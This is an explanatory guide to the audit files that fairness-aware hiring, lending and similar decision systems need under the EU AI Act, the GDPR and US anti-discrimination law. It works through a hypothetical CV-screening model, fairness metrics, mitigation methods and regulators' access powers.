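# Audit records for fairness-aware decision systems under EU and US rules

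## What a fairness audit asks for, and the terms used

A fairness audit examines whether an automated decision system treats demographic groups fairly. An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people in a way that makes or shapes a decision about them. Employers use such software to sort job applications, lenders to grant credit, insurers to price policies and public agencies to allocate benefits. The members of each demographic group share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

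In practice, an audit starts when a board member, an outside auditor, a regulator or a judge asks an organisation to prove that a model it already uses is fair. The organisation has to answer with an audit file, which is the whole set of documents, test results, charts, logs and model versions it keeps for this purpose. Much of the file has to exist before anyone asks. For example, an organisation that didn't store the cut-off score it used last March can't later show which applicants that score excluded.

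### The running example

A hypothetical employer with offices in Germany, New York City, Colorado and California uses a model bought from a vendor to screen CVs and recommend which applicants to interview. The vendor trained the model under a demographic-parity constraint, which required the share of applicants recommended to be about equal across groups. This makes it a fairness-aware model, meaning one whose data, training or decision thresholds were adjusted to reduce differences between groups. The vendor is the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. US state laws often call the provider the developer.

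The same model has a different legal position in each of the four places. In Germany, the EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the resulting duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. New York City's rule on hiring tools took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Colorado's new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In California, a federal court let state civil-rights claims proceed against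 a vendor of screening software in June 2026, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

### Who asks, and who reads the file

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set in advance. Many so-called audits do not meet this definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI within larger systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were only concepts or proposals.

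In an internal review, the organisation's own audit team reads the file, ideally before launch, and reports to developers and managers who can still change the model. These readers can see everything, including failed tests. Outsiders seldom see the results, which is one reason that, as Verma and colleagues note, the public does not find internal audits credible.

An independent auditor comes from outside and has no stake in the result. Under New York City's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor is not independent if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The auditor works from the data, and the employer must post a summary on its website for the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI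 companies rather than hiring software, proposes a similar division, with full reports for boards, executives and some regulators and shortened or redacted ones for everyone else.

What an independent auditor can find depends on what the organisation hands over. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) observes that the debate has centred on access to the model, although more data or computing power may make an audit possible when a company refuses that access. For example, New York's bias audit is a yearly independent test of outcomes by demographic group, for which the auditor needs counts of applicants and selections but not access to the model.

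In an inspection, a regulator checks the file against a statute. The inspector is an official or, in certain cases under the AI Act, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to check high-risk systems. The notified body examines the technical documentation and the procedures for developing and using the system. A missing document can itself be a breach, however well the model performs.

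In litigation, the first people to read audit records are the plaintiffs' lawyers and their statistical expert, and a judge decides what they may see. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in the Northern District of California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over forty. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 on what evidence Workday had to produce. Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data, the tests served to provide legal advice and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. It could also withhold its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. It had to produce its own federal workforce filings because it uses the same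 tools to hire its own staff.

An organisation may be able to withhold tests run under a lawyer's direction from the plaintiffs. But the reasoning in the court's order would hardly protect tests that it runs for a regulator or publishes to comply with New York's rules. An organisation that wants both confidential tests and public evidence probably needs to test separately for each. The order also shows that one party may not hold the whole audit file. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the ruling on applicant data to Workday's contract, under which each customer owns its content.

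Such gaps can surface years into a case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up an age-discrimination group of more than 15,000 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and that for the overwhelming majority of the group, there is no evidence that the software ever scored them. The judge will hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027. Both concern records, and an employer with demographic data and a log of each scored application could settle such points quickly.

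### What the file contains

The parts of the file are much the same whoever reads it. In the running example they sit with two organisations.

| Component | What it holds | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Purpose, inputs, outputs and the weight of the score in the hiring decision | Vendor, with the employer's account of actual use |
| Data description | Origin, period and make-up of the data, and the source of the demographic labels | Vendor for training data, employer for applicants |
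| Test results | Selection and error rates by group, with counts and dates | Whoever ran or commissioned the test |
| Charts | Plots of those results, each tied to a test run | Whoever ran the test |
| Model record | The stored code, data version, settings, thresholds and software environment needed to rerun the model and its tests | Vendor |
| Decision logs | Each applicant's score, the model version, the outcome and any human override | Employer, perhaps on the vendor's servers |
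| Approvals | Who accepted the model and its fairness settings, when and why | Both |

A single figure usually depends on several rows. An auditor who doubts a selection rate will want the logs used for the count and the model version that produced them.

### The fairness measures

The simplest measures compare outcomes. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, here a recommendation for interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives an example close to the running example. An employer asks a vendor for a bias audit of a CV screener, and the vendor supplies data from several employers. The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

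The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, but it is not a legal test of discrimination. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law, and that even there a plaintiff must show a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

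Demographic parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write it as follows, where A is the protected attribute and h(X) is 1 if the model selects an applicant with features X and 0 if it does not:

E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)] for every group a

The left side is the selection rate of group a and the right side is the rate for all applicants together. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the selected applicants were any good. To ask that, an auditor needs one more column of data, the true outcome Y, which in this case is whether an applicant was in fact qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. Equalized odds, a measure that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016),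 in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires both rates to be equal across groups:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0

They also proposed a looser version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

To extend the city's example with invented figures, suppose that 700 of the men and 600 of the women were qualified, and that the tool selected 560 of those men and 420 of those women.

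| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, of all applicants | 667 of 1,390 | 555 of 1,181 |
| Selection rate | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| Selected, of the qualified (invented) | 560 of 700 | 420 of 600 |
| True positive rate | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Selected, of the unqualified (invented) | 107 of 690 | 135 of 581 |
| False positive rate | 15.5% | 23.2% |

The tool comes within one percentage point of demographic parity, but the rate of favorable decisions is ten points lower for qualified women than for qualified men, and nearly eight points higher for unqualified women than for unqualified men. Fairlearn describes equalized odds as the stricter measure, which is misleading because a model can pass either measure while failing the other.

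Equalized odds also requires a label for whether each applicant is qualified. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, so for most applicants the label records a recruiter's opinion and may reflect that recruiter's bias. Selection rates can be calculated without this label, which makes them much easier to audit.

### Where a fairness adjustment happens

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the data, the training or the finished scores, and the choice determines what else the audit file must hold. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 123 covered methods applied before training, 212 during it and 56 after it, with some publications in more than one category.

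Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. In the version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the weights cancel the statistical link between group and outcome. Suppose women made up 40% of past applicants and the employer hired 30% of all applicants. With no link between sex and hiring, hired women would make up 12% of the records. If they make up only 6%, each of them gets a weight of 2. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) notes that methods that work on the data are considered intrusive because they change the dataset. Retraining on the raw data alone will produce a different model, so the file needs the data as they stood before the change, the weights or the script that computed them, and the group labels behind the weights.

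Constrained training is the method in the running example. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Agarwal and colleagues add a condition, with a tolerance ε that the developer chooses:

minimise error(h) subject to |E[h(X) | A = a] − E[h(X)]| ≤ ε for every group a

Their algorithm trains a model, measures how far each group's selection rate falls outside the tolerance, and raises the penalty on the violations. It then converts the penalties into new costs for individual training examples and trains again, stopping when neither a different model nor different penalties would improve the result by more than a set amount. The output is a collection of models, each with a probability. For every new applicant, the system draws one model at random according to these probabilities and uses its answer. The randomness allows a better trade-off between accuracy and parity, and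 the system does not need an applicant's protected attribute to make a decision.

This method is awkward to document. *FIFA* (2022) points out that it has to store all the intermediate models to make predictions. The model record therefore needs every one of them with its probability, and the decision log needs the random draw for each applicant. Without these, nobody will be able to explain why one CV passed and an identical one failed. A variant called grid search avoids the problem by producing a single model with no random draw. In either case, the file should state the constraint and the tolerance, and include a test on fresh data. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, cautions that adjustments during training guarantee nothing about the test set. Agarwal and colleagues do prove guarantees for finite samples, but these assume that new applicants come from the same population as the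 training data, which a vendor that trained on American CVs cannot assume in Germany.

Changing thresholds does not alter the data or the training. The model scores everyone, and the organisation sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the chosen rates are equal. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the cut-offs that satisfy equalized odds with the smallest loss of accuracy, using randomisation where necessary. The system needs each applicant's group when it makes a decision, so the log has to record the protected attribute beside the score. The file has to contain every cut-off, its approval and the dates it applied.

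Such a file also records that two people with the same score got different decisions because of their group. That looks like disparate treatment, the US term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. But the developer was probably trying to avoid disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification, whatever the intent. *Fairness in Ranking* warns that adjustments at the decision stage may face legal challenge.

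A vendor that takes its adjustment method from a toolkit may struggle to describe it. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for such methods. It covers the software version, the point at which the method intervenes, the combinations of protected attributes it can handle, the definition of fairness it applies and whether it guarantees the result. They checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits and found that 13, including the constrained-training methods in the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits, had no clear statement of which combinations of attributes they support. The vendor in the running example might therefore have to test the software to tell an auditor whether the parity constraint covered sex and race separately or in combination.

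## Working out which records EU law requires

Two EU laws determine which records the employer's German office and its vendor must keep. The AI Act regulates the screening model as a product and puts most of the paperwork on the vendor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what the employer does with applicants' personal data. The AI Act is far more specific about fairness, but its duties for hiring software start only in December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant in Munich must rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.

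### Whether the model is high-risk

The AI Act's documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose purpose appears in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that annex lists recruitment and selection. Addleshaw Goddard notes that this includes software that filters job applications and screens CVs. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example. Annex III also lists credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits, so a bank, an insurer or a welfare office would follow most of the same steps.

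The vendor might try to use the exception in Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. Software that only converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. The European Commission says the exception does not cover a job-matching system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers, and the model in the running example does much the same. According to AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, the exception is also unavailable to any Annex III system that profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it includes automated prediction of a person's performance at work, which a CV screener can hardly avoid.

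The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives more examples. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the guidelines separate the systems under each Annex III purpose into those that are high-risk, those that are not, and those that the exception covers. The Commission issued the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation, so a vendor should not treat them as settled.

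A vendor that claims the exception must still write down its assessment before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council refused. They did shorten the entry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted the short summary of the vendor's reasons, but the entry will state which condition of the exception the vendor relies on. Authorities can still request the full assessment, though the public can't.

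### Who is the provider

The vendor fits the Act's definition of a provider because the system carries its name, and the employer fits the definition of a deployer because it has authority over the system's use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows no change to either definition. The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU, so it covers screening that the New York office runs for a job in Munich.

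An employer can unintentionally become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the model on the employer's own applicants could qualify, as could setting a separate cut-off for women. The employer would then be responsible for full technical documentation of a model it did not build.

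The 2026 amendment makes that position somewhat easier by requiring the original vendor to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the ceiling for this category of fines as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

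The EU AI Act gives vendors less help in getting information from their own suppliers. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and access that a supplier must give, but it exempts suppliers who publish free and open-source tools. A vendor that took its parity constraint from an open-source toolkit therefore cannot use Article 25(4) to find out which combinations of protected attributes the constraint covers.

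### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems, including hiring software, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed to make the start dates depend on its confirmation that technical standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected this condition and fixed the dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards exist.

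Systems already on the market get an exemption that could last for years. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model rather than the individual copy, so if the vendor sells its screener to one German customer in November 2027, it can sell the same version to others in 2029 without any Annex IV documentation. The exemption covers operators generally, including the employer. Official guidance from AKOS is out of date on this point and gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off.

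This exemption could discourage vendors from correcting bias. If the vendor discovers in 2028 that its model selects qualified women less often than qualified men, retraining the model to close the gap could count as a significant design change and make every duty apply at once. None would apply if the vendor left the model unchanged. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, the same test that can turn an employer into a provider, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger in those terms. Even if it changes nothing, a vendor relying on the exemption would need proof of its first EU sale and of the design at that date.

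The 2 August 2030 compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities probably applies only to those already on the market. It appears in the paragraph on existing systems, so it more likely ends their exemption than gives the whole public sector more time. Cooley, however, presents it as a general extension for the public sector. If the narrower reading is right, a city that buys a new screening model in 2028 would not have until 2030 to comply.

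### Which documents each side owes

| Document | Who owes it in the example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Vendor | Before sale, then kept current |
| Conformity assessment and EU declaration of conformity (Articles 43 and 47) | Vendor | Before sale |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | With the system |
| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | Vendor | Before sale |
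| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | Vendor | Part of the technical documentation |
| Records of human oversight, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Employer | During use |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Nobody, because the employer is a private company | Before first use |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Employer | Before processing starts |

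According to the European Union, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve an independent assessment body. A vendor of hiring software assesses its own system and signs its own declaration of conformity, with no outside check required before the sale. The first independent reader of the technical documentation may be an inspector, years after the model went into use.

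The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, check that the data it feeds in are relevant, monitor the results and keep logs (the retention period is covered under the model record). It must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

The database is public, but only public authorities have to register their use of a system, so an applicant could look up the vendor's product there without learning which employers use it. The entry includes the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups, but it contains no audit results as such. The instructions may be the only place where an applicant could find such a figure.

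### Annex IV, item by item

The 2026 amendment left Annex IV unchanged, although smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form. The table covers the points relevant to fairness, based on the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*.

| Point | What the provider must describe | What that means for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended purpose, version and relation to earlier versions | Recommending applicants for interview, and the release the employer used |
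| 2(a) | Development steps, including third-party tools and any changes to them | The toolkit that supplied the parity constraint |
| 2(b) | Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions about groups of people; what the system optimises for; trade-offs | The constraint, its tolerance and the accuracy given up for it |
| 2(d) | Origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data; selection, labelling and cleaning | Whose CVs, from which countries and years, and who judged them |
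| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data and metrics, including those for "potentially discriminatory impacts"; test logs and reports | Selection and error rates by group |
| 3 | Accuracy overall and for specific groups; foreseeable risks of discrimination | Accuracy for men, for women and for other groups the model will score |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why demographic parity rather than equalized odds |
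| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Each retraining and each new threshold |

Point 2(b) requires the vendor to give reasons for imposing demographic parity, which is plainly a key design choice because it puts equal selection rates ahead of equal error rates. The wording on trade-offs is narrower and covers only those made in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements. A vendor that added the constraint because customers wanted it could argue that it need not document the loss of accuracy. That argument looks weak, since accuracy is itself one of the Act's requirements.

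Point 3 calls for accuracy figures for each group, which a parity test does not produce. The tool in the earlier example selected men and women at nearly the same rate, but on the invented figures for qualified applicants, it classified 1,143 of 1,390 men (82%) and 866 of 1,181 women (73%) correctly. A file with only selection rates would not show this gap and would be incomplete under Annex IV. To measure accuracy, the vendor needs labels for which applicants were actually qualified, and such labels are open to doubt.

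Point 2(g) requires all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A vendor that runs six fairness tests and prefers the sixth result must therefore file the reports from the other five as well. An unsigned dashboard chart does not meet the requirement, and neither does a result that someone reconstructs after an inspector makes contact.

### Examining the data for bias

Annex IV sets out what to document, while the duty to look for bias comes from Article 10, which covers training, validation and testing data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 2(f), the provider must examine these data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under 2(g), it must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and under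 2(h), it must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Article 4a allows it to process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

Paragraph 2(f) singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Hiring models can easily create this kind of feedback. If the employer interviews only the applicants whom the model recommends, the next training set will contain performance data only for people the model recommended, and it won't reveal the model's mistakes about everyone else.

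The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the geographical setting. A vendor that trained on American CVs would have to explain how it allowed for German school certificates and apprenticeships, and for a workforce with different minorities. The law requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". A summary on the Commission's page describes the data as "free of errors" without that qualification, but the summary has no legal force.

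Article 10 governs data sets, but a model can treat groups differently even when its data pass every check. Outcomes fall under the testing and accuracy items in Annex IV and the general duty to manage risks in Article 9.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. The private employer in the running example does not have to do this assessment, but a city government using the same CV screener would.

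The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. Drawing on the vendor's information, it identifies the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must keep the assessment up to date and notify the authority of the results, using a template that the EU's AI Office is to develop. Since the 2026 amendment, it can copy or cross-reference parts of its data protection impact assessment.

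None of this requires a statistical test. A welfare office could name single mothers as a group at risk, describe its appeals procedure and submit the form without counting how many single mothers the system turned down. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states may require more of public bodies than Article 27 does, whereas the duties of providers are fully harmonised. If that is right, a German public employer could have to answer extra questions that its vendor does not.

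### What authorities may demand

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. Article 74(12), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, as far as their task requires. An inspector can therefore recalculate the provider's figures. To obtain source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. For a bank's lending model, the inspector will usually come from the financial supervisor.

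Under the new wording of Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents through the market surveillance authority. If the authority lacks the records, it has to obtain them from the vendor or the employer without undue delay. The European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows the old first paragraph, which let these bodies request documents directly. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can also request a technical test of the system. An equality body might have the authority run pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name through the model, which would produce evidence that the vendor did not help prepare.

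The EU's AI Office, instead of a national authority, will supervise some vendors. The amended Article 75 makes it the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of systems that are part of a very large online platform. The exceptions to this authority do not include hiring software. The AI Office would therefore supervise a screening tool built into LinkedIn, which the Commission designated as a very large online platform in 2023, while national authorities would still supervise an outside employer who used the tool. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data.

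The amendment postponed only the rules on classification, requirements and duties, so these inspection powers have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, so an inspector who asked for the CV screener's Annex IV file today would probably have no basis for the request.

### What the GDPR already requires

Article 35 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In particular, it requires one where an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make significant decisions about them. CV screening fits that description well. The employer must write the assessment because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data. It must describe the processing, assess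 whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. Discrimination is one of the risks to consider, but Article 35 does not require any count by group.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. If an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Many employers assume that Article 22 does not apply to them because a recruiter makes the final choice.

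The Court of Justice made that assumption risky in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the agency would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

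The judgment concerned lending, but its reasoning also applies to a recruiter who follows the model's recommendations almost every time. The employer's decision logs would become the main evidence. If recruiters interviewed 97% of the recommended applicants and 1% of the rest, the employer would find it difficult to argue that the model only advised them. Frequent overrides with recorded reasons would support that argument.

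In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to that person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

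A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in access. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The employer must therefore be able to reconstruct a single decision and test variations on it, such as whether one more year of experience would have led to a recommendation. Constrained training can complicate this because the vendor's method may draw one of several models at random for each applicant. That draw would be part of the procedure actually applied, so the explanation would have to include it.

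A rejected woman can learn from such an explanation why the model rejected her, but not whether it rejected women more often than men, because the explanation concerns only one person.

Article 86 of the AI Act also requires employers to explain significant decisions they make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. This right to an explanation does not depend on full automation, so it will cover cases where recruiters exercise real judgement. In practice, it also won't apply until the classification rule takes effect in December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. The amendment to the AI Act did not alter it, but the Commission proposed a revision in a separate bill in November 2025.

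### No metric, and standards that are late

The AI Act sets no fairness metric or threshold, not even a rule of thumb like the American four-fifths rule, and it doesn't require charts. The vendor chooses the metrics for discriminatory impacts, and Annex IV requires it to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. Two vendors could therefore test the same model, one for demographic parity and the other for equalized odds, reach opposite conclusions, and both submit complete documentation.

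Harmonised standards could narrow this choice. At the Commission's request, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, is drafting standards for the AI Act. Once the reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that doesn't use them has to describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means. If suitable standards don't appear, the Commission can adopt common specifications.

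Work on the standards is well behind schedule. In June 2025, when the duties were still due to start in August 2026, Davenport (2025) presented Article 10 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* as convenor of one of the committee's working groups. The committee's programme includes a standard on managing bias (prEN 18283) and another on the quality of data sets, but the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management. In July 2026 the European Union gave their delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and Orrick still described the delayed standards as a major challenge for implementation.

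Even a finished standard on bias may not set a limit on the gap between groups. It could instead require a provider to choose metrics by a set procedure and justify the result, which would make audit files easier to compare. The vendor can't wait for the standard, because it needs dated test reports for a version it first sells after 2 December 2027 and has to choose its metrics well before then. It may have to run the tests again if the standard requires different metrics.

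## Working out which records US law requires

The United States has no equivalent of Annex IV. No federal statute requires the vendor or the employer in the running example to compile a file on how a model treats different groups. Banking, employment and health regulators each ask for a few records, and several states ask for others. Beyond that, a careful organisation keeps records as evidence in case someone sues it for discrimination.

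The doctrine of disparate impact largely determines what the evidence has to prove. Intent is irrelevant to a disparate-impact claim, so the argument is about selection rates and the organisation's reasons for using the model. According to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the policy, Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate the doctrine from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Several states have instead acted to preserve or extend it.

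### Banks and other lenders

For fifteen years, the nearest thing to a federal audit file was the documentation large banks kept under SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In it, the Federal Reserve asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13.

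The new guidance still discusses how to develop, test, validate and monitor models, including those a bank buys from a vendor. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical credit scores but not generative or agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to seek public comment. A bank that uses a language model to read loan applications therefore has no federal model-risk guidance written for that use.

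A bank that follows the guidance closely may still learn little about fairness, because it can thoroughly validate that a score predicts default without comparing approval rates by race. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance issues. The OCC had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact.

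The larger change for lenders concerns Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Since 1977 the regulation had contained an "effects test", under which a lending practice could break the law because of its results. A rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices lenders, had then ended its own disparate-impact enforcement.

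A lender that refuses a completed application must still send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the application. The notice must either give the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to obtain them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, including any credit score it used. The lender must therefore be able to trace each refusal to the inputs that caused it. Like an explanation under the GDPR, the notice concerns one applicant and does not compare groups.

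Lenders also cannot safely stop testing by group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) points out that courts, not the CFPB, decide what ECOA means, and that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact claims under it. The Fair Housing Act and the laws of several states still allow such claims against mortgage lenders. The CFPB signalled that lenders may keep monitoring outcomes by group for their own purposes. Plaintiffs have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court might judge a loan refused in 2026 after both the regulation and the administration have changed.

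The rule may not last that long. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Employers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still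 win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

The details of which records to keep for this come from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, rather than from the statute. Under the guidelines, employers are to keep figures on how each selection procedure affects applicants by sex, race and ethnic group. Where those figures show adverse impact, the employer also needs evidence that the procedure is valid, such as a study showing that people with higher scores do the job better. The four-fifths rule comes from the same guidelines. For the CV screener, the employer would need selection rates for each job. If the impact ratio for women fell to 0.7, it would also need a study linking the model's scores to performance in that job, and a vendor's general accuracy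 figure would hardly be enough.

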